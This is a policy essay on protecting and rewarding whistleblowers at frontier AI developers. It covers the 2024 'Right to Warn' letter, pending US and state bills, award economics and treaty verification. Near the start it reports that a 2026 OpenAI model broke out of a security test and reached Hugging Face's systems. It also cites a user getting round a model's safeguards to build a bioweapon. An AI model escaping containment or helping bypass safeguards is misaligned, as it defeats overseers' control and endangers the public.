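The chip bill would pay people for reporting a clear offence. But an employee of a frontier AI developer, meaning a company or state project that trains the most capable AI models, can discover something more dangerous that breaks no law. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* gives the example of a model that is extremely helpful to a user who gets round its safeguards to make a biological weapon. If the company releases the model anyway and no law forbids that, California's general whistleblower statute does not protect an employee who warns the government.

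Staff at AI companies usually see dangers in development before outsiders do. In 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of a security test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) imagine an employee who had foreseen this and warned the government. They find it unclear whether American law would have protected that person.

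In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had been a governance researcher at OpenAI. The company required departing employees to promise never to criticise it, even using public facts, or lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign, which put nearly $2 million at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, apologised and promised to remove the terms from future contracts.

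Lawyers for OpenAI employees also complained to the SEC in 2024. They argued that the company's agreements broke the SEC's rule against impeding reports and made staff waive any whistleblower award. Anyone who signed and then reported would have risked the full personal loss with no chance of an award to offset it.

### What 30 whistleblowers can show about awards

Beri and Baker studied past whistleblowers to advise governments on an AI whistleblower office, which would receive and investigate tips and reward the people who sent them. They chose 30 cases from 1978 to 2020, across 15 industries, from lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, which works with whistleblowers. For each case, they spent 90 to 180 minutes reading interviews and news reports and recorded 58 details about the person, the wrongdoing and the apparent motives.

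The whistleblowers were mostly well-educated people in mid-level or senior jobs at large organisations. At least two-thirds first reported within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. Half first reported inside the organisation, but at least 83% eventually reported to someone outside it.

Moral motives were far more common than financial ones. Money partly motivated eight people (27%). Five of them (17%) hoped for money from outside the organisation, such as a share of a False Claims Act recovery. Five expected to gain from their own employer, as an auditor might after uncovering a fraud, and two had both motives. An award program would add only to the first motive, so 17% is the more relevant figure.

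Even the 17% figure is weak evidence about how well awards work, because hardly anyone in the sample could have won one. Beri and Baker count four people who used a legal procedure that might have paid them. One filed a retaliation complaint, and the other three sued under the False Claims Act, two of them successfully.

Beri and Baker recommend paying AI whistleblowers a percentage of the sanction, much as the SEC does. They would pay more than the SEC's 10 to 30% unless sanctions are large enough for that share to make up for the careers that AI whistleblowers stand to lose. They cite a claim by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that Meta had offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. They also note that the industry is small and close-knit, so a whistleblower may lose friends as well as a job.

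The 30 cases give little support to this advice, since everyone in the sample reported and almost nobody stood to gain an award. The argument for paying comes from other research that Beri and Baker cite, including Givati's models, Wallmeier's review of experiments and the record of the SEC program. That research makes awards a reasonable idea where there is a monetary sanction to share, but it does not show that AI whistleblowers need more than 30% of it.

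The cases are more informative about what holds people back. At least 43% of the whistleblowers had feared retaliation, and at least 47% had faced social pressure. At least 40% had doubted that anyone would act on their report. Beri and Baker could judge this in only 17 cases, and in 12 of those the person had doubts. These people reported anyway, so doubts may be even more common among those who stayed silent.

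Offering a bigger percentage as an award does little for people who expect the authorities to ignore them. Raising the chance of success from 5% to 10% increases the expected award as much as doubling the award percentage does, and it also appeals to people who only want the danger stopped. The cases therefore better support Beri and Baker's less prominent recommendations, which include enough staff to handle tips, publicity for the office and an advice service for people unsure whether they have seen a violation.

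They also suggest visas for foreign whistleblowers and witness protection for those who receive threats. They advise governments to consider introducing a program gradually, because AI companies could cite a very generous one as an argument against audits.

### The laws and bills so far

Lawmakers have so far tried to protect AI whistleblowers without paying them. None of the measures below offers an award.

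| Measure | What an insider can safely report | Who it protects | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Violations of federal law involving AI, security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI, and failures to respond to a serious danger | Employees and contractors, including former ones | Introduced in May 2025, not passed |
| Amendment to the annual defence bill | Nearly the same | Nearly the same | Proposed in June 2026 |
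| California's SB 53 | Violations of the act, and risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage | Employees who work on safety | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's general whistleblower law | Violations of law and dangers to public health or safety | Employees in any industry | In force |
| EU AI Act and whistleblower directive | Violations of the EU AI Act | People who learn of them through work | AI Act enforcement from August 2026 |

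The most ambitious American measure is the federal bill, U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). Employees could report to a regulator, the police, the attorney general, any member of Congress or a manager with the power to act. Someone who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor, and could sue in federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. Remedies would include reinstatement and double the lost pay.

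The bill covers dangers that break no law, as the signatories of the 2024 letter wanted, but its wording is awkward. It protects reports of a "failure to appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger". Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, warn that an employee might have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. The company could then cite any response, however cosmetic, in its defence. The bill reduces this problem by protecting anyone who reasonably believes such a failure has occurred. Even so, deleting "failure to appropriately respond" would spare employees an argument about what counts as appropriate.

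The bill also excludes people the developer does not pay. Outside organisations often test new models under an unpaid partnership, and their researchers may notice that a developer has published only its favourable results. Gitau and colleagues describe a similar problem under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, where officials dismissed over 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower complaints, many because the person worked for a subsidiary of the listed company. The SEC's award program does not have this gap, because outsiders can also claim awards.

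SB 53 is narrower. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), it protects employees involved in risk assessment, safety management or incident response. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments restricted who qualifies. An engineer on another team who finds an alarming test result may have no protection under SB 53. California's general statute still protects that engineer for reporting a violation of any law, including SB 53, so the restriction matters most for dangers that break no law.

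New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will impose safety duties on frontier developers. The state's general whistleblower law already covers dangers to public health and safety. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) treats that wording as the model for other states, because an employee does not have to show that the danger could kill 50 people or would arise in a particular way.

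OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed a European code of practice that includes whistleblower protections, according to *Frontier AI Regulations*, a guide by METR, which evaluates AI models. The EU's whistleblower directive requires authorities to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months.

The federal bill's prospects are uncertain. Smulison's *The Future of AI Regulation* describes the Senate and House versions as still pending. The sponsors' best chance has been the defence bill, to which Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons proposed adding nearly identical protections. Like the chip bill, the federal bill will lapse if it does not pass, either on its own or through the defence bill, before this Congress ends.

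The state laws are also at risk from federal action. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026) reports that President Trump signed an order in December 2025 intended to block states from regulating AI. A bipartisan House draft, the Great American AI Act, would add its own whistleblower protections and restrict state laws for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

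### Why protection should come first

An award depends on a sanction, which requires a violation. If a developer releases a dangerous model legally, there is no sanction to fund an award, so the government would have to pay from another source. Protection from retaliation does not depend on a fine, so it can help the employee in the bioweapon example. Tech Policy Press' *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* makes a similar point about the federal bill. Congress typically offers awards when it sets standards for a whole industry, and it has not yet set such standards for AI.

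People who have come forward at AI companies also seem to have wanted the freedom to speak more than a reward. Kokotajlo was willing to lose almost $2 million in shares for that freedom. Most employees would hesitate to do that, and removing the threat to their shares might lead some of them to come forward at little public cost.

Shares give AI companies unusual power over their staff. Employees of a private company usually cannot sell their shares on the open market and have to wait for the company to arrange a sale. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures showing that engineers at Anthropic earn a median of about $557,000 a year, 44 to 57% of it in equity.

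Suppose an engineer on that pay reports a danger, loses the job and is out of work for a year. Double back pay under the federal bill would come to about $1.1 million if a court counted the equity, or roughly $480,000 to $620,000 if it counted only the cash. The bill's text does not settle whether equity counts toward back pay. Sayidali and colleagues propose adding a sentence that explicitly lists taking away equity as a form of retaliation.

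Many AI workers in the United States also depend on their employer for a visa. If they are dismissed and have to leave the country, they will find it hard to pursue a claim there. Ganz and Koch propose giving whistleblowers temporary permission to stay once there is reasonable cause to believe that the reported conduct took place.

Confidentiality agreements can silence people even when no court would enforce them. The federal bill would stop a company from using such an agreement to defeat a whistleblower's claim, but it would not punish the company for writing it. Gitau and colleagues want a ban modelled on the SEC's Rule 21F-17. Such a ban would help employees who are still deciding whether to speak.

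Even a well-drafted law can't fully protect whistleblowers, because it can be hard to prove why someone was dismissed. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and a court might struggle to as well. The federal bill would help by requiring the whistleblower to show only that the report contributed to the dismissal. Gitau and colleagues would go further and presume retaliation if the employer acted within 90 days.

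For a senior researcher in a small industry, the largest loss from reporting may be that other companies will no longer hire them. An award could make up for that loss in a way that legal protection cannot. Ganz and Koch's list of best practices does not include awards. The omission is understandable while so few AI laws carry large fines, but it leaves the best-paid insiders with little to offset the risk of reporting.

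### What the SEC program already covers

AI employees can already earn an SEC award for reporting that their employer deceived investors. Securities fraud law applies to private companies that sell shares as well as to listed ones. Suppose a developer raises money by telling investors that its new model passed a safety test, when the model had failed. If an employee reports this and the SEC collects $100 million, the award would be between $10 million and $30 million.

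The False Claims Act could apply if the developer told the same lie to win a federal contract. But both programs pay for exposing a deception, which may have little to do with how dangerous the model is. If the developer had told its investors that the model failed the test and released it anyway, the public would face the same danger, but there would be no securities fraud. The SEC also has no reason to pay for a report that a company misled the public or a safety regulator, unless investors relied on the same statement.

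An insider therefore has a reason to present a safety problem as an investor problem. That may be the best option available, but the report then goes to an agency set up to police financial markets. SEC staff can compare what a company told investors with its internal test results, but they are less likely to know whether those tests were good or what to do about a dangerous model that is already in use.

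### How large an award could be

California could in principle add awards to SB 53, since the law already has fines, but the fines are too small to support awards like the SEC's. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and the SEC pays only when sanctions exceed $1 million, so no single violation of SB 53 would qualify under the same rule. Without that threshold, a 30% award would be at most $300,000 per violation.

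An employee with as much to lose as Kokotajlo would not report for that amount even if payment were certain. The higher percentage that Beri and Baker suggest would not be enough either, because the entire $1 million fine is only half of what he stood to lose. With an award of 30% and a 20% chance of success, the state would have to collect more than $33 million for a purely self-interested employee to break even on a $2 million loss.

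New York's RAISE Act allows penalties of up to $3 million for a repeat violation, which would pass the SEC's threshold and produce an award of up to $900,000. That might persuade a junior employee who expects to find another job quickly to report, but probably not a senior researcher.

European fines can be much larger. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum fine would be €900 million, and an award of 10 to 30% of that would be €90 million to €270 million.

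| Fine collected | Award at 10% | Award at 30% | Chance needed to offset a loss of 2 million, at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million (SB 53 maximum) | $100,000 | $300,000 | Impossible |
| $3 million (RAISE Act, repeat violation) | $300,000 | $900,000 | Impossible |
| €900 million (EU maximum in the example) | €90 million | €270 million | Under 1% |

The EU would not need awards that large. At 1% of the fine, the whistleblower would receive €9 million, and someone who expected to lose €2 million would break even at a 22% chance of success. A smaller share would also reduce the temptation to fabricate evidence. But €900 million is the maximum fine, and actual fines may be far lower, so a guaranteed minimum in euros might be more useful to an insider than a high percentage.

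The federal bill has no fines. Gitau and colleagues propose fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue per violation, or up to $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion. Ganz and Koch would ideally send such penalties to the person harmed. Together, these proposals could pay a whistleblower more than most SEC awards, but the company would be fined for retaliating against the whistleblower, not for the danger they reported. This could deter retaliation, but it would be an odd way to attract information, because someone whose employer did not retaliate would receive nothing, however valuable the report.

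### Keeping dangerous details out of the wrong hands

Evidence about an AI model can itself be dangerous, unlike most evidence of financial fraud. An employee who wants to prove that a model helps with biological weapons may hold the instructions it produced. The Institute for Law & AI warns that a law protecting every kind of disclosure could help criminals or foreign governments copy such capabilities. A company could also hire a rival's employee to obtain the rival's secrets and then describe the theft as whistleblowing.

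Since 2016, federal law has given people immunity from trade secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not clearly cover reports of a danger that breaks no law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act protects only a "lawful act" of reporting, so a company could argue that an employee who revealed trade secrets about a legal but dangerous model had acted unlawfully and lost the protection. Congress could remove the doubt by extending the immunity to reports of the dangers the bill covers.

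The Institute for Law & AI suggests designating a government office experienced in handling sensitive AI information to receive reports, possibly as the only place where reporting is legally protected. An insider could tell the office which test the model failed and where the company keeps the results, without copying the dangerous output. The office could then inspect the results on the company's premises. The federal bill is much looser, because an employee could take the material to any member of Congress. California's *SB 53* at least exempts employees' reports from the state's public records law.

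Awards would encourage insiders to use such an office. The SEC pays people for information they give to it, and an AI program could likewise refuse to pay for anything first published online. In Beri and Baker's sample, all four people who sought anonymity had gone to journalists or WikiLeaks. Leaks to the press are more likely to become famous, so the sample probably exaggerates the pattern. Still, some people may leak because they know of no official channel that would keep their names secret.

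Advocates have not settled whether the law should ever protect someone who goes public. Ganz and Koch advise against such protection in the United States because it would be unprecedented there. Both also worked on the proposals by Gitau and colleagues, published the same month, which would protect public disclosure if other reporting had failed or the danger was serious and imminent. One compromise would protect employees who say publicly that a danger exists, but not those who publish the technical details.

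A single protected channel would leave insiders with no other protected way to report if the office ignored them, as the SEC ignored Markopolos. Ganz and Koch want the agencies that receive reports to have technical experts and firm deadlines. Even the EU's three-month deadline could be too slow for AI, since a company might release the model within weeks. An employee who has heard nothing by then has a strong reason to call a journalist.

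## Paying without a collected fine: early awards, fixed sums and insured fines

An AI company can release a model within weeks, but an award that is a share of a fine often takes years to arrive. The insider gets nothing if the violator has no money, or if the warning stops the harm before anyone has broken the law. In both cases C in the insider's formula is zero, so a higher percentage would not increase the award.

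A government can avoid the problem by promising a sum A that does not depend on a fine. Reporting is then worthwhile if

p × A + m > L

where p is now the chance of whatever event triggers the payment. Whoever designs the program has to choose the event and find the money.

### Payment when prosecutors file charges

On October 20, 2026, the Justice Department (2026) announced the Fraud Whistleblower Incentive Program, which pays $10,000 to $30,000 for a tip that leads to criminal charges. It covers health care fraud and fraud against benefit programs such as food aid, unemployment insurance and student aid.

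The Justice Department's *Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026) calls for original, truthful information in writing and full cooperation, and it excludes anyone who actively took part in the fraud. Under the written rules, the Department can pay without a conviction, around the time it files charges and generally once they are unsealed. Every award is at the Department's discretion, according to EconoTimes' *Trump’s Fraud-Tip Reward Claims Clash With Justice Department Rules* (2026). Tipsters can still claim a larger award elsewhere if the case later brings in a lot of money.

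The Department's 2024 program for corporate crime pays only if the government obtains more than $1 million in forfeited assets. Someone who exposed a care home owner who had stolen $400,000 and spent it would get nothing from that program, but could get up to $30,000 from the new one.

President Trump described different terms when he presented the program.

| | Written rules | Trump's description |
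|---|---|---|
| Amount | $10,000 to $30,000 per tip | 1%, with no limit |
| What triggers payment | Criminal charges | No prosecution needed |
| Who decides | Justice Department | The president |

Trump said the 1% would apply even to a $100 billion fraud, according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will compensate fraud whistleblowers* (2026). That would be an award of $1 billion. For a fraud of less than $1 million, though, 1% is below the written minimum. Bacall (2026) reports in *DOJ flooded with thousands of fraud tips after cash incentive launch* that a White House official gave another version, in which the tip must lead to a conviction or a significant federal enforcement action. An accountant who reports a $50 million fraud because of the president's promise might expect $500,000 and receive $30,000 or nothing.

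Even the top award of $30,000 is small for anyone with a career to lose. With a 20% chance of charges, it is worth $6,000 on average. It may be enough for a former employee or a patient's relative, who risks much less. Awards of $10,000 to $30,000 could also discourage reporting. In the experiments on crowding out, $1,000 slightly reduced people's willingness to report and $56,000 increased it, but those studies did not test amounts in between.

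The early payment may be more useful as a supplement. A clerk who loses her job after filing a False Claims Act suit could live on $30,000 for some months while the suit continues. In *The Joker's Wild*, Edward Baker (2026) expects the program to be less effective and less transparent than the existing ones and fears that it could further erode the rule of law, though he accepts that the long wait under those programs is a legitimate concern. He also objects that it largely duplicates the corporate program and partly overlaps with the False Claims Act. That is true for large frauds, but neither offers much to someone who reports a small fraud by a person with no assets.

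Paying at the charging stage weakens one safeguard against false reports, because a fabricated story has to convince only prosecutors and perhaps a grand jury, not a trial jury. But a witness who has already been paid has less to gain from a conviction, unless a larger award is still pending.

The Department received thousands of tips within days, according to the official who runs its fraud division. The SEC's experience with mass senders suggests giving that number little weight. The Treasury has committed $25 million to the program, which has an initial term of three years. If all of the money went to awards, it would pay for about 830 awards of the maximum size or 2,500 of the minimum.

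This design avoids the delay and works even when the violator has no money, but it still requires a crime that prosecutors can charge. A version for AI would need another trigger for payment, such as a regulator's finding that a developer had concealed a failed safety test.

### Rewards for exposing a secret bomb

U.S. Congress' *Atomic Weapons Rewards Act of 1955* (1955) promised up to $500,000 for original information about atomic weapons, or "special nuclear material" such as plutonium and enriched uranium, that someone had illegally made in the United States or brought into it. No one has to be charged for the informant to be paid. Information about an attempt also qualifies, so an insider can earn the reward by exposing a plot before a bomb exists.

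At first, an Awards Board chaired by the Treasury Secretary decided on rewards. In 1974 Congress gave that power to the attorney general and extended the law to conspiracies and illegal exports. The attorney general needs the president's approval for a reward of $50,000 or more. The current text, in the *War and National Defense* title of the U.S. Code, also provides for waiving immigration requirements for foreign informants.

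Under the law, an informant "shall be rewarded", but there is no minimum, so the attorney general could comply by paying very little. The $500,000 maximum has not changed since 1955, when it was worth roughly $6 million in today's money.

It is unclear whether the government has ever paid anyone under this law. If it has not, that would not show that the law failed, since there may have been no secret bombs to report. But an insider deciding whether to trust the offer has no known award to go by.

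The State Department's Rewards for Justice program has a much longer record of paying. Since 1984 it has offered public money for information about terrorists, and more recently about foreign hackers and election interference. Its offers often reach $5 million or $10 million, and the department has reported paying more than $250 million to over 125 people, or about $2 million each. In 2003 one informant received $30 million for revealing where Saddam Hussein's two sons were hiding. The payments are discretionary, as under the atomic law, but the department advertises each offer with a sum and often the name and photograph of the person sought. Advertising matters because a reward achieves little when potential informants have never heard of it, as the experience of the American wildlife agencies showed.

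A government could offer a similar reward for exposing secret AI development. The sum would have to be closer to those of Rewards for Justice than to the atomic law's $500,000, which would not cover a $2 million loss even if payment were certain. Deciding what deserves the reward would be harder, because no test for whether an AI model is dangerous is as simple as a laboratory test for enriched uranium.

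Staged violations would also be a bigger worry. Keeping the award below the fine deters them only where there is a fine to pay. Hardly anyone could build an atomic bomb so that a friend could report it for the award, but a few engineers could start a small illegal training run for that purpose. Without a fine, prison sentences would have to deter them.

### Fines that an insurer pays

Rewards like these cost taxpayers money. In *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime*, Hanson instead proposes that everyone carry insurance against fines of at least a few million dollars, and that fines replace prison for almost every crime. Private bounty hunters would collect evidence, prove the offence in court and receive a bounty. Because the insurer pays the fine, the hunter need not worry whether the offender has any money. The insurer also has a reason to watch its clients, and could charge less to those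 who accept monitoring.

In *Bounty Hunter Blackmail*, Hanson proposes a fine equal to the harm divided by the chance of being caught, plus the cost of enforcement. An offence that does $10 million of harm and has a 25% chance of discovery would carry a fine of $40 million before enforcement costs. In *Expand Bounty Hunting*, he suggests raising the bounty slowly after the crime, so that it stays low for easy cases but eventually attracts a hunter to hard ones. An insider who already has the proof would then gain by waiting, unless a colleague might claim the bounty first.

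*Fine insured bounties as AI deterrent*, a short essay labelled "hare-brained scheme", applies the idea to AI. A state would fine anyone who tries to advance the technology and give the money to whoever turned them in. Extinction Bounties, a website devoted to the proposal, has since worked it out in more detail. Its *How large should an extinction bounty be?* values a life at $10 million, so a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8.2 billion people counts as $82 billion of harm. Nobody could pay that much, so the site suggests a fine of around $1 million per person, which bounty hunters could claim again, possibly every day, if the work continued.

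### Fifty people and one secret

Supporters of the scheme expect it to turn colleagues into informants. If a banned project has 50 staff, each with an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody reports it is 0.98^50, or about 36%. If a bounty raises each person's chance to 5%, the chance that nobody reports it falls to about 8%.

Extinction Bounties' *The Gist* goes further and calls such enterprises "virtually doomed to fail". But colleagues don't decide independently, because they may share a belief in the project or a fear of the same boss. Suppose there is an even chance that nobody on the team would ever report, and that otherwise each member has a 4% chance of reporting. The average is still 2%, but the chance that nobody reports is now about 56%. A developer can also tell fewer people. If five people know the secret and each has a 5% chance of reporting it, there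 is a 77% chance that nobody does.

One of the site's own examples shows that the prospect of a very large award does not always end misconduct quickly. Michael Bawduniak, a former employee of the drug company Biogen, received about $266 million under the False Claims Act after the company settled over covert payments to doctors. He had spent seven years documenting the payments. The scheme lasted for years even though the Act offered such an award throughout.

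If the bounty equals the fine, people who report themselves also have a loophole, because they pay the money to themselves. The site describes this as a useful way to tempt nervous participants to confess, but a whole team could report itself every day and keep working at almost no cost. Setting the bounty at half the fine would close the loophole, since each confession would then cost $500,000. But a wider gap between fine and bounty lets a violator gain more by paying an informant to keep quiet.

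### Whether the scheme suits AI

Somebody has to define the offence. Extinction Bounties proposes that the details be "left a little fuzzy". It would allow existing models but calls training a more powerful one "probably fine-worthy". This seems a serious mistake, because an insurer cannot set a premium for an undefined offence and an engineer cannot tell whether a new job is legal. A limit on the computing power used in training would be clearer, though it would prohibit some harmless large models and allow some dangerous small ones.

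Insurers might not offer the cover. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, the law professor Gabriel Weil points out that no plausible insurance policy could pay the damages if an AI system killed a million people. Noema's *Your AI breaks it you buy it* argues that the law should hold developers liable for creating uninsurable risks when their systems cause smaller, related harms. Insured fines apply even earlier, because the developer owes the fine for the training run whether or not it hurts anyone. Lawmakers can also set the fine at a level that insurers can cover.

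Fining 50 employees $1 million each would total $50 million, less than the $100 million or more that Extinction Bounties' *The Forward* gives as the cost of losing a full airliner. If the fines were charged daily, they would reach $1.5 billion in a month. Extinction Bounties credits aviation insurers with making flying safer by refusing to cover careless airlines. But those insurers can calculate premiums from decades of accident data, and they cover accidents, whereas training a banned model is a choice. Insurers usually exclude deliberate wrongdoing because a client with cover has less reason to avoid it. If every insurer refused to cover the fines, compulsory insurance would amount to a ban on frontier development. Some supporters would welcome that, but legislators could pass such a ban directly.

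Insurers would also have mixed motives about evidence. In a fictional story on the site, an underwriter buys incriminating documents about a company and uses them to set an employee's premium, but does not publish them because the proof is incomplete. After the company fails, the underwriter sells the documents back to its founder at a profit. The site presents this as a success. An insurer that would have to pay the fine has an even stronger reason to buy evidence and keep it secret.

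Hanson himself warns that a large difference between the bounty and the fine can lead hunters to create crimes. With AI, a hunter could recruit engineers for a project, hide that it was illegal, and then report them. The essay on AI even lists as an advantage that high bounties might lead people to bring researchers in from other states and collect the bounties on them. At a minimum, the law would have to deny the bounty to anyone who had encouraged the offence.

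Harmless research would suffer too. If a case costs $50,000 to bring and the bounty is $1 million, a hunter profits on average from any accusation with more than a 5% chance of success. Making hunters who lose pay $200,000 towards the defendant's costs would raise that threshold to about 21%, but many weak cases could still be worth bringing. According to the essay, someone with a history of buying graphics chips would pay higher premiums. That person could be a medical researcher or someone who tests models for dangerous abilities.

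The people who most need deterring are the least likely to be insured, since a developer that hides a training run will probably not buy a policy against being caught. Extinction Bounties' *What if someone cannot pay an extinction bounty they are guilty for?* proposes jail for offenders who run out of money, which may deter them but provides no money to pay the informant.

The requirement to set money aside in advance could work without the bounty hunters. A regulator could make each licensed developer post a bond, as the *Aquarosa*'s owner and operator had to do before their ship could leave Baltimore. Once inspectors had confirmed an insider's report, the regulator would pay the insider a fixed award from the bond. Officials would judge the offence, and nobody would make a living from accusing researchers. A project that had never applied for a licence would have posted no bond, so the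 reward would have to come from public funds.

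## Rewards for reporting breaches of an AI treaty or by a state project

A government, or a company it protects, may secretly train an AI model. Regulators in that country are unlikely to punish the training run, and other countries have firm grounds to object only if it breaks an agreement the government has signed. No agreement limiting AI development exists yet, but researchers have drafted one and studied how countries could check compliance. They rely partly on insiders to report violations.

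### What an agreement would forbid

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task, until someone could build it safely. They accept that the political will for this does not exist today.

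The draft would ban training runs that take more than 10^24 calculations in total, and require approval and monitoring for those that take between 10^22 and 10^24. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about four times the upper limit. The draft would also bar anyone from keeping more than 16 top-end AI chips, 16 of which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. It would restrict research into better AI chips and into training methods that need far less computing power.

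Inspectors can watch a data centre only if they know where it is. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of checks, each meant to give some assurance even if the others fail. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. Many of the technical tools still have to be built and tested.

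*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) rates whistleblower programs as highly feasible and estimates that they would take less than a year to prepare. People can also report on loosely worded promises that no sensor can measure, such as a commitment to follow a safety plan. But the feasibility rating mainly reflects how easy a program is to set up. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of such programs unclear, because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

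OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors. If each person on a secret project of that size had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 94%, compared with 18% for a team of 20. Shared loyalty or fear would lower both figures.

Secret projects may also need fewer people and chips over time. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run that takes 10,000 chips now would take about 370 in three years. AI could also replace many of the engineers. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring these AI systems to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A government could remove that behaviour, but it would need people to do this, and they could report the government themselves.

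### The Cold War precedent

Disarmament researchers faced a similar problem in the 1950s. Melman (1958), in *Inspection for Disarmament*, found that inspectors would struggle to find missiles that a country had already hidden. But secretly building 200 to 400 large missiles would take 40,000 to 80,000 person-years, and a single defector could reveal the effort. Melman therefore proposed "inspection by the people", which would make it every citizen's duty to report violations to an international inspectorate. People would report by post, and the inspectorate would keep sending itself test letters to check whether anyone was intercepting the mail.

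In March 1958, the sociologist William Evan tested the idea with a survey in six countries. People said whether they favoured international inspection to prevent nuclear weapons and missiles, whether reporting secret weapons work should be a duty, and whether they would report it themselves.

| Country | People asked | Favoured inspection | Favoured a duty to report | Would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
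| United States | 1,610 | 70% | 73% | 80% |
| Britain | 1,000 | 72% | 54% | 50% |
| France | 287 | 85% | 74% | 63% |
| West Germany | 282 | 92% | 86% | 73% |
| India | 250 | 78% | 71% | 63% |
| Japan | 200 | 91% | 80% | 83% |

Evan had expected support to fall as the questions became more personal. It did in most countries, but it rose in the United States, where many people gave as their reason that people should obey the law. Scientists and engineers, who would be best placed to recognise a violation, were more willing to report than everyone else (84% to 69%). Only 51 of them were surveyed, so their true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower. In every country, people who worried more about nuclear war were also more willing to report.

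These answers are weak evidence of what people would do. *Arms Control Procedure* (Portnoy, 1971) points out that the question asked about "someone" secretly making weapons, and many people may not have pictured their own government. Saying yes to an interviewer also carries no risk. The survey did not ask about rewards, and it covered no communist country. Melman's own volume describes secret rearmament in Weimar Germany, where the authorities could draw on much of the population's strong ideological commitment.

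### Szilard's million dollars

In *On Disarmament*, the physicist Leo Szilard (1961) proposed rewarding people who exposed major violations of a disarmament treaty. After the treaty, the American president would tell the public that any hidden bombs were the work of over-zealous agencies and that citizens had a patriotic duty to find them. Anyone who exposed a major violation would receive $1 million tax-free from the President's Contingency Fund, roughly $11 million in today's money, and would be free to move abroad with their family and the money.

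Szilard saw two weaknesses in this. If nobody had hidden any bombs, people would soon stop looking. And Soviet citizens would find it hard to believe that an agency had acted against its government's orders, so they might be confused by such an appeal.

His solution was a game in which the government would appoint small committees to hide some real bombs, and pay the members a yearly bonus equal to their salary for as long as the bombs stayed hidden. The government would give an international commission sealed envelopes, some describing the hiding place of each bomb and others containing blank paper. Citizens would earn a reward for each bomb they found. By opening a random sample of envelopes from time to time, other countries could estimate how long a bomb was likely to stay hidden.

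If citizens found 60% of the hidden bombs each year, a bomb outside the game that was equally easy to find would have only a 6% chance of staying hidden for three years. Szilard thought a cheating government could do no better than the committees. That seems too optimistic, because a government that was really cheating could choose more loyal people and threaten them with much worse than losing a bonus.

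The game could still be useful for AI. Each country could hide a few racks of chips and let the treaty's inspectorate reward whoever reported them. This would show insiders that the inspectorate follows up tips and pays, whereas there are no known awards under the American atomic rewards law of 1955.

Szilard discussed the role of citizens with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in October 1960 and came away convinced that Moscow would seriously consider it. Khrushchev had told a public meeting the month before that he was ready to sign such a proposal "at any time". But he risked little by promising this, because no treaty was close. Szilard had not decided whether the Soviet government could create conditions in which its citizens would dare to report breaches.

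By 1971, according to Portnoy, politicians and academics had almost completely ignored the idea for years. Rotblat (1993), also a physicist, revived it after the Cold War in *Societal Verification* but doubted that money should play much part. He thought people should report out of moral duty and feared that rewards would encourage false reports.

### What the draft AI treaty offers insiders

The whistleblower article in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues protects anyone who gives credible information in good faith about an actual or planned violation. It also covers reports of other activities that pose a serious risk of human extinction, so it could protect someone who reports an unforeseen danger. Employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and researchers qualify. The article also protects their relatives and close associates if they help or are at risk.

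Member countries would have to prevent retaliation, including dismissal, prosecution, imprisonment and visa cancellation. Confidentiality agreements could not stop anyone from reporting. Whistleblowers could report anonymously, and countries would offer them and their families asylum, travel documents and safe transit.

The article also provides for "incentives", but it does not specify an amount, a fund or an event that triggers payment. Commentary elsewhere in the draft suggests that countries could offer financial incentives. An insider cannot weigh an unspecified payment against a prison sentence, so a real treaty would need to specify these terms.

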